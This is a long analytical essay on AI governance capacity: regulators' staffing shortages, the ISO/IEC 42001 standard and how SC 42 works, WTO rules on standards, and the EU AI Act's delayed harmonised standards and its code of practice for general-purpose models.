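The Chinese government also tries to stop its experts from leaving. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had to hand their passports to its parent company. Such limits can prevent a foreign company from recruiting someone at a conference, but they also give ambitious researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

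It is hard to show that the recruitment schemes have worked. China's share of leading researchers has grown quickly, but its universities train far more of them than they used to, and few established researchers return from America, according to the Carnegie figures. Bonuses probably matter less than whether a researcher can get a visa, enough chips and interesting colleagues.

### The people who enforce the rules

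Agencies that supervise AI have few staff for the amount they have to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security had between 500 and 600 employees in 2024 and received close to 40,000 licence applications a year across all controlled products. It posted about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer could inspect three sites a week, inspecting 1,000 data centres and chip dealers would take more than six years.

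The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but not all of them work on enforcing the AI Act, because the office also handles research funding and industrial policy. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for its first year in 2024. These figures are at least a year old and may have changed with recent hiring. Still, Britain, which has few legal powers over advanced models, appears to have built a larger testing team than the United States, where most of those models come from.

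Private assessors add capacity, but they also need people who understand AI. About 50 notified bodies could certify medical devices in the EU by 2025. For voluntary certificates, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires firms that audit companies' AI management systems to use auditors who know about AI as well as auditing. This makes certificates more credible but shrinks the pool of qualified auditors, at least at first. Because the standard covers audits of a company's procedures, an accredited auditor may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

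### How a shortage weakens the other layers

When an agency has too few inspectors, companies still send in their forms but nobody checks them. The yearly reports on foreign employees are a small example. According to the bureau's guidelines, companies often report "no change" when a visa has expired, and a specialist then has to follow up. Without that specialist, the bureau would have all the reports but not know how many were wrong. The promises that come with H200 licences depend even more on follow-up.

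A shortage of licensing officers causes delays, and an employee cannot do controlled work while her application is pending. If the government decided that some AI know-how needed a deemed-export licence and ten companies each had 300 affected employees, the bureau would receive 3,000 separate applications. It could take years to process them, which would amount to a ban, or approve them with little scrutiny.

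A shortage of assessors can block a market completely. A company in Paris, for example, can't sell its stroke software without a certificate. Legislators then come under pressure to postpone the certification requirement. The public goes without the product while the company waits for a certificate, or without the protection if the requirement is postponed.

Government agencies find hiring difficult partly because of pay. Most US federal employees on the standard scale could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025. A package of $100 million is more than 500 times that, though few researchers get such offers. Some accept lower pay because they care about the work, as Britain's institute has found while paying up to about £145,000. But an agency that loses its three best testers may be unable to run a particular test. US agencies also have to fill most jobs with citizens, and the EU AI Office normally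 hires only EU citizens, so neither can recruit from the same international pool as the companies it supervises.

AI tools can relieve some of this pressure. A model can compare a résumé with published papers or search shipping records for a shell company far faster than an official can. It can also read the logs that technology control plans require. If 1,000 employees each ask an internal model 200 questions a day, nobody can read all 200,000 exchanges, but software could flag the most suspicious 0.1%. Someone with enough expertise to distinguish chemistry questions from weapons questions would still need to review those 200 exchanges each day.

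Companies can use the same tools to produce longer applications and safety reports at almost no cost, which gives officials more to read. The companies under supervision also make the best tools. An agency that uses a company's model to examine that company's reports needs staff who can test the model independently, and such staff are the hardest for it to hire.

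## How international standards bodies shape what is deployed

An agency that can't hire enough experts can draw on some outside expertise by referring to a technical standard. Its officials then don't need to devise their own tests, and companies know in advance what evidence to prepare. This gives standards bodies a good deal of influence over which AI products reach the market.

### The main bodies

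The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) consist of national standards bodies, one for each country. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. It had published six standards by December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. By September 2024 it had published 32 and was working on 44 more, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

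The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's telecommunications agency. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and ETSI is a European telecommunications standards institute whose members are mostly companies. The ITU and IEEE examples in the table come from Agarwal and Nene.

| Body | Who decides | Examples of its AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | AI terms, risk management, management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) |
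| ITU | Governments, with companies taking part in the drafting | A way to grade how intelligently a mobile network manages itself (Y.3162) |
| IEEE | Individual engineers or companies, depending on the project | Levels of transparency for autonomous systems (7001), robustness tests for image recognition (3129) |
| ETSI | Mostly member companies, with national bodies voting on formal European standards | Basic security requirements for AI systems (TS 104 223) |

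Nobody assigns topics to international standards bodies, so they can end up writing competing standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named duplication by newer groups as one of its challenges in its *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020). It responded by giving other organisations, including ITU, IEEE and ETSI, a formal link called a liaison, which lets them see and comment on drafts.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 was written

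SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops, sells or uses AI. The committee began looking into the need for such a standard in 2019.

The table compares the current procedure, from the ISO/IEC directives (2026), with what happened to 42001. An earlier edition applied then, with the same thresholds in the main votes but slightly different time limits.

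| Stage | Current rule | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote for 8 to 12 weeks | In the work programme by September 2020 |
| Working and committee drafts | Experts write the text, then members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | 2020 to 2022 |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | British public comment from November 2022 |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote for 6 weeks, and nobody may make technical changes | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
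| Publication | Within 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |

Countries join SC 42 either as participating members, which must vote on its drafts, or as observers. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of them must also promise to send experts, so that members can't approve work that nobody intends to do. These experts then write the draft in a working group. Under the earlier directives of ISO/IEC (2024), most of them act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of the country that appointed them.

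The chair decides whether members have reached consensus on the committee draft, normally without a vote. The directives define consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. A member that still disagrees has a right to be heard and can appeal, but has no veto.

Members of the public can comment on draft standards through their national body. BSI, the British body, published the draft *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) for this purpose, and the AI Standards Hub, a British website, reminded readers to respond before early January.

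To pass, the enquiry and final drafts each need the support of at least two thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. Suppose 36 participating members vote, 25 for and 11 against. That 69% support is enough, but nine other national bodies also vote, eight for and one against. The draft fails because 12 of the 45 votes, or 26.7%, are negative.

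Each participating country has one vote in SC 42, so Malta's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China. About 16 of the roughly 40 participating members are EU countries. If they voted together, they could block any draft, but they would need other countries' votes to pass one.

National bodies can then publish the standard as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards did so without changes in July 2024 (*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, 2024). The European bodies adopted it in 2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of their version. Adoption makes a standard easier to cite in local laws and contracts, but doesn't by itself oblige any company to follow it.

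### What a certificate shows

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a private certification firm, because ISO and IEC don't certify anyone themselves. The firm's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires a company to decide which of its activities its AI management system covers, adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then choose measures to deal with them. An annex lists possible measures, and the company has to justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

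A certificate is therefore evidence that somebody in the organisation is responsible for AI risks and follows a written procedure, but not that a particular system is safe. ISO (2023) describes 42001 as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

Suppose two companies sell software that looks for strokes in brain scans. One product finds 95 of every 100 strokes and the other finds 80. Both companies have assessed the risk of a missed stroke, recorded why they accept it and planned how to monitor it. Both could be certified, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy. Each company chooses its own target, and an auditor should object if the company ignores it.

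The certificate may also cover only part of a company. If a large company certifies just its cloud division, the standard's requirements don't apply to the research laboratory that trains the company's models. Customers who see only a logo on a website can easily miss this.

Testing a system can reveal problems that an audit of procedures would miss. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt software from an art installation that recognises emotions in faces, and assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which examines individual systems in detail. The original test data contained too little information on race and age to show whether the software worked equally well across these groups. Further testing uncovered inconsistent performance and gaps in the documents. The researchers fixed these problems,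 and the new version met the criteria for fairness and reliability, two of the catalogue's six areas. Because the study covered one system, assessed by the people who had rebuilt it, it can't show how often certified companies have such problems.

### Adoption and effects

Large AI companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, before ISO and IEC published requirements in July 2025 for the firms that audit against the standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that in April 2024 the committee's guidelines for auditors and handbook for small companies were still at the preliminary stage. Early certificates may therefore reflect rather different audits.

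Certificates are hard to count because many competing firms issue them. A total would also give a company that certified one small product team the same weight as one that certified everything.

The best evidence on whether such certificates change behaviour comes from older management standards. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American industrial facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved their compliance with government regulations. This makes it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 has some effect. But environmental inspectors already had measurable limits to enforce, and most AI systems have no equivalent limits. A company that improves its AI procedures may not know whether its products have become safer, and researchers would find it even harder to tell.

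### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Legislators can give a standard legal force by citing it, as the EU does with harmonised standards. American states have referred to standards more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, but not to comply with those standards in full. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a possible defence to a company that follows a recognised risk-management framework and finds its own violation through an internal review. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the Act before it took effect.

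Public buyers can require a certificate without any new law. If a French public hospital asks for 42001 in a tender, the Paris company needs the certificate or equivalent proof to win the contract. A separate World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on government procurement encourages this, since its member governments should base technical specifications on international standards where these exist.

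Private contracts spread the requirement further. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its suppliers, so a certified hospital has reason to ask the Paris company about its procedures, and the Paris company has reason to ask the same of the firm that labels its scans. A small supplier may end up paying for an audit because of a contract clause written by its customer's customer.

Insurers could have a similar effect by charging certified companies less or refusing to cover others. But to set a sensible discount, they need to know whether certified companies cause fewer losses, and they have little history of AI claims to judge from. For now, a certificate is probably more useful to an insurer as a sign of a well-run company than as a measure of risk.

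### The WTO rule

WTO law presses governments, rather than companies, to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards if they exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. If a regulation serves such an aim and follows the relevant standards, Article 2.5 presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

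The rule has decided trade disputes. The EU used to reserve the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a suitable label. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU. It also held that the complaining country must show that the standard would have been effective and appropriate. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, it decided that a body's documents don't count as international standards unless the body is open to all WTO members.

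This gives ISO and IEC a strong reason to keep their procedures open. Their directives list the six principles WTO members agreed on for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

The rule has less force for AI than it had in the sardines case. It covers goods, so it could apply to a scanner with built-in AI, but an online chatbot is normally a service. It also concerns the characteristics of products and how companies make them, while ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages itself. Enforcement is weak too, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. The rule probably has most influence when officials are drafting a regulation and look for an existing standard to avoid arguments with trading partners.

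### Who takes part

The American standards institute, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat. Wael Diab, also from the United States, has chaired the committee from the start, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to the committee's page at ISO. The secretariat nominates the chair and the parent committee approves the choice. Chairs must put aside their national position, but they have influence because they judge whether there is consensus. People from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China have led the five working groups. Since October 2026, new rules have encouraged secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, as ISO (2026) told its members in a letter.

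Poorer countries are fairly well represented in SC 42's formal membership. Developing countries supplied more than a third of SC 42's national members in 2024, and Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among those that have joined as participating members. But a country can vote on a finished draft even if nobody from that country took part in drafting it. The 2024 business plan reports more than 800 experts and about 250 people at each main meeting, but doesn't break these figures down by country or employer.

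Taking part requires time and travel. An expert who works on a standard one day a week for three years spends about 150 working days on it. A large technology company can assign several such experts, but a charity with five staff would use 4% of its working time to provide one. The committee has held main meetings in Sunnyvale, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna and Seoul, all expensive to reach from Kigali. When the pandemic moved meetings online, attendance rose from about 150 to more than 220. Interest in AI was growing anyway, but the increase suggests that travel had kept some people away. Meetings are now hybrid, and about half of attendees join online.

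Civil society has little formal representation in SC 42. ISO lists 29 outside organisations with liaisons to the committee, most of them industry groups, other standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. The clearest exceptions are Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and two of the three are European. Liaison organisations can comment and help write drafts, but they cannot vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a more limited liaison and also cannot propose new standards. Campaigners can also join through their national bodies, which costs less, but they must first persuade their own country's delegation.

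### American, Chinese and UN policy

The US government leaves much of the work on standards to industry. The American National Standards Institute is a private non-profit organisation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinates federal agencies' participation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help industry develop voluntary standards and to oppose foreign rules it considers burdensome. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, criticised many international efforts for promoting heavy regulation or coming under the influence of Chinese companies. US export controls had once made that influence harder to counter, because some American companies avoided standards meetings that Huawei attended.

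China's government directs standards work more closely. A state agency represents the country at ISO and IEC, and some national standards are themselves compulsory. One of these, in force since September 2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China also published an action plan that month, which supported the work of ISO, IEC and ITU as well. A new organisation's documents would count as international standards under WTO law only if membership were open to all WTO members.

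The United States and China both take part in SC 42, but they want different kinds of body to lead on AI standards. A committee where companies supply most of the expertise suits the United States, which has the largest AI companies. China is better served by an intergovernmental organisation, where it can win support from developing countries that have a vote but few AI experts to send.

The UN has mostly tried to coordinate existing bodies. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for cooperation on AI standards. ISO, IEC and ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. The General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments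 together, but neither writes technical standards.

### Are standards too slow for AI?

ISO/IEC 42001 took at least 39 months to go from the work programme to publication. BSI opened the draft for comment on 14 November 2022, 16 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the text predates the products that many companies now apply it to.

ISO and IEC tightened their deadlines in October 2026 and now automatically cancel any project that hasn't reached its final vote within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have needed that extension, because its final vote began at least 37 months after the project started. Committees can also publish a technical specification, a less formal document, while they work towards agreement on a full standard.

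Deadlines help when a standards project is waiting for someone to do the work, but not when nobody knows how to write the test. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why the second problem is common. A standard test has to give similar results in different laboratories, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. Companies also update models often, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. The paper suggests that standards require stable measurements rather than identical outputs. For example, a laboratory might run stroke software several times on 1,000 scans and check that its accuracy stays within one percentage point.

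SC 42 has had trouble with its timetables. Filip (2024) reported in *Opening Plenary Report, Versailles, October 2024* that the committee's working group on trustworthiness wanted to extend the revision of a standard on the quality of AI systems from 24 to 36 months, and a project on AI that nudges people's behaviour from 18 to 36 months.

Management standards don't date quickly. The requirement to assess risks before release made as much sense for ChatGPT as for the systems of 2020. But the standards that last longest tell us least about whether a product is safe. Tests for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, need updating every few months, and a three-year process with national votes is a poor way to produce them. Standards bodies are better suited to setting definitions, rules for record-keeping and how laboratories should report their results.

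### Value judgements in technical committees

Some technical choices are also moral or political ones. Suppose a hospital uses software to check the scans of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have had a stroke. At one setting the software finds 95 of the strokes and wrongly flags 180 healthy patients, while at a stricter setting it finds 88 and wrongly flags 60. Choosing between them means weighing missed strokes against extra scans and anxiety, and engineers are no better placed to do that than anyone else. A standard that required software to find at least 90% of strokes would rule out the stricter setting for every hospital that followed it.

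Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards should define how to measure errors and leave the acceptable level to standards for each sector. This division is sensible because a level of error that is acceptable in content moderation may be dangerous in medicine. A medical standard would involve people with medical knowledge, but a technical committee would still decide, and patients might still have no vote.

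The usual defence of leaving these decisions to standards committees is that legislators can't set thousands of error rates, and if no committee does, each company will choose its own in private. That is a real possibility, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies decide which risks to accept. A committee that publishes drafts and has to answer comments is more accountable than a company deciding in private, but less accountable than a parliament or a public health agency, and the finished ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs to read.

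Committee members don't always agree on how far to go into such questions. SC 42 passes most of its resolutions unanimously. But when it decided in October 2024 to hold a ballot on a template for documenting an AI application's ethical implications, Germany and Britain objected and Australia and Brazil abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

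Governments can keep the most important value judgements by setting the acceptable level of harm in law and leaving standards committees to decide only how to measure it. For example, a health regulator could require stroke software to find 90% of strokes, and the standard would specify how many scans to test, from which kinds of patients, and how to report the uncertainty. Regulators often avoid this because it takes expertise they lack and makes them responsible for the threshold.

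## When the law waits for standards: the EU AI Act

Since 1985 the EU has left much of the detail of its product laws to standards bodies. Under a policy called the New Approach, legislators write only the "essential requirements" for a product, and harmonised European standards set out how to meet them. The standards bodies have produced more than 3,600 of these standards in three decades, according to BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from Europe's consumer organisations.

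The AI Act applies the same method to software that scores exams, sorts job applications or detects strokes. This time the method failed because the Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to begin before the standards existed.

### From a request to a presumption

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent one to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. The current version, M/613, covers subjects such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

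The committee's draft goes through public comment and a vote by the national standards bodies, as at ISO and IEC. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which articles of the law. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers.

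Under the presumption, if the Paris company tests its stroke software according to a cited standard, an assessor starts by assuming that the method is good enough. If there is no cited standard, the company can use any method it likes but has to defend it step by step, and one assessor might reject a method that another accepted. Authorities can still order a dangerous product off the market even when the presumption applies.

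For some biometric systems, a missing standard also changes who checks them. Under Article 43 of the Act, a company that sells remote face recognition can assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, it generally has to pay a notified body to assess it. Companies that sell recruitment or exam-scoring software assess their own products in either case.

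### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the Act provides no metric or threshold for this and that, by its own account, methods of measurement are still lacking. Before an assessor can check a product against Article 15, somebody has to choose a metric, a test and a pass level.

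Choosing a metric is harder than it sounds. The table compares the sensitive and strict settings of the stroke software from the previous section with a useless program that never flags anyone. The test covers 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a stroke.

| Software | Strokes it finds | Flags that are correct | Patients it classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting | 95% | 35% | 81.5% |
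| Strict setting | 88% | 59% | 92.8% |
| Program that flags nobody | 0% | No flags | 90% |

Engineers usually call the last column "accuracy", and by that measure the useless program beats the sensitive setting. A standard for stroke software would probably have to use the first column as well. Other products need different metrics. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that keeps out the harmful ones. Similarly, a shop may accept false alarms in order to catch thieves. A standard that covers all high-risk AI can list the metrics and require companies to justify their choice, but it can hardly choose one for everybody.

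The test also has to cover robustness, meaning that performance stays stable when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues divide this into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For stroke software, the share of strokes found might have to stay stable when a hospital uses a different scanner model or a lower radiation dose, or scans larger patients than those in the software's training data. A self-driving car also has to cope with people who deliberately try to fool it, which is much less of a worry for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

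A test also needs enough cases. If the software finds 95 of 100 strokes, its true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so the result doesn't reliably show that the software meets a 90% requirement. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96%. Repeating the test for each type of scanner would take thousands of scans from stroke patients, which a small company may not be able to get.

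Setting a pass level is harder still because, as Bisconti and Galisai argued, it has to differ between fields. Tamponi and colleagues propose separate standards for each field, plus a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. The Commission's request already allows for specifications by sector, but the committee would have to write many more documents when it is already late with the general ones. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted was a technical report surveying ways to assess neural networks.

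### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The European Parliament's research service gives most of the dates in this table.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards and sets a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk duties due to start in August 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
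| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The EU adopts the postponement |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first of the standards |

The original timetable was unrealistic. It allowed about 23 months for a whole set of standards, when ISO/IEC 42001 alone had taken at least 39. The Commission also requested the standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work from a draft that was still changing.

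Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have saved time, but the European Commission rejected it as a standard for quality management because its purpose and its definition of "risk" differ from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the organisation's own plans. Under such a standard, a company could manage its commercial risks well and still pay too little attention to the people its hiring software rejects.

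In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, how detailed the requirements were, and how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. These demands are reasonable for a standard with legal effect, but they are hard to meet when researchers still disagree about how to test AI.

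The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of them would have started. Companies that sell AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. Makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

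Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She is right that the postponement doesn't make accuracy easier to define. But the committee needed time, and enforcing the duties in August 2026 without standards would have left every company and assessor to improvise.

The postponement also left companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 with little advantage over competitors that waited, and both may now expect another delay. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

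CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public-comment stage, with the aim of finishing by the end of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves months but gives national bodies less chance to check late changes. The deadline looks optimistic, since the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a working draft that had not gone out for public comment in early 2026, and only one standard was finished by October.

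### Does the first standard count yet?

The October standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. The standard can help the Paris company organise its tests of the stroke software, but it does not specify what share of strokes the software should find.

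As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. In February it told the European Ombudsman that it had cited no standard for the AI Act, and the Parliament's research service recorded the publication of EN 18286 in October without mentioning a citation. A company that follows the standard today therefore has good evidence of careful management but probably no presumption of conformity.

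The delay does little harm for now, since Article 17 won't apply to anyone until December 2027. But the Commission still has to assess the final text, and it can refuse to cite it if it doesn't meet the law's requirements. Even after citation, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. A company that buys the standard and reorganises its procedures now takes a small risk of having to change them again.

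### Why general-purpose models have a code of practice

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025 but still have no harmonised standards to follow.

The reason is mostly timing. The Commission based its 2023 request on its original proposal for the Act, and the Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The chapter's duties applied a year after the Act came into force, which was far too soon for a standards committee to produce standards. The Act therefore lets providers use a code of practice to show compliance until standards exist.

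Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the code in less than a year, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, usually those above the 10^25 threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

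The code's main legal weakness is that following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards bring the presumption. Suppose the AI Office decides that a company was too careless in assessing the risk of its model helping with a cyberattack. The office would have to overcome the presumption if the company had followed a cited harmonised standard, but following the code would only count as evidence in the company's favour.

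In everyday dealings the difference may be small, because the AI Office oversaw the code's drafting and is unlikely to punish companies for following it. The difference would matter more in court, where judges could interpret the Act differently from the office, or if the office changed its interpretation of what the code requires.

The code also binds only the companies that have signed it. Meta has the same legal duties as Google but can choose its own way to show that it meets them. The Commission could approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give it "general validity" across the EU. In an inquiry opened in February 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain how it decides whether to do this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

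For these models, a code may work better than a standard because experts can revise it quickly enough to keep up with new tests for dangerous capabilities. Providers lose certainty without a standard, but the largest can best cope with this because they have big legal departments.

### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

If following a standard counts as following the law, the people who write the standard have some of a legislator's power. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to see the affiliations of the experts involved, the clients of any who were consultants, and the minutes of meetings.

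The European Commission replied in February 2026 that, according to a survey within JTC 21, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on a platform that only members can use, "independent" experts might still have industry clients, and a headcount doesn't show who does most of the drafting. The Commission can't check the figures against the membership list, which gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether Corporate Europe Observatory or the Commission is right, which is a good reason to publish the experts' affiliations.

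The Commission also defended industry's central role, since companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a convincing argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the committee could disclose them and let the experts stay. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies' members sell standards, so they might lose money if drafts were free, but publishing a list of participants seems unlikely to have that effect.

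Other interests are also represented. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year to take part in standards work, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. But those grants cover every kind of product, from toys to lifts, and the Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

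The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and properly reviews their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. On this point, her decision supports Corporate Europe Observatory's view that the process should be more open.

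Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice did much to strengthen the complaint. The 2016 *James Elliott* case concerned an Irish building that cracked because of the stone under its floors. The Court held that the harmonised standard for the stone was part of EU law, and that the Commission had to monitor closely how such standards were made. In March 2024, the Court ruled on the Commission's refusal to release toy safety standards on copyright grounds. It held that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because people need to be able to read the law.

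The second ruling is of limited help with the AI standards. The Commission considers a standard part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. If so, the ruling gives the public no right to read EN 18286 free of charge before then, and companies that want to prepare early have to buy it. The Commission also believes that the ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Someone would have to bring another case to settle that question.

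### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" as a fallback if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver inadequate work, and if the Commission doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard, while a company that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good.

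Common specifications would address several complaints about standards. Representatives of the member states would vote on them, anyone could read them free in the Official Journal, and the Commission would be openly responsible for the choices in them. They can also be precise. In 2022 the Commission adopted specifications for some high-risk laboratory tests, including HIV tests. These set out the samples a maker must use and how well the test must perform.

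HIV tests were a much easier subject, though, because laboratories had decades of experience with them and agreed on what a correct result was. For most high-risk AI, officials would face the same lack of agreed tests that has slowed the committee, with fewer experts to help them. The Commission would also have to repeal its own specifications once it cited a harmonised standard on the same subject, and companies that had built their procedures around those specifications might need to start again.

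In February the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct, but following it gives no presumption of conformity, and a court can disagree with it.

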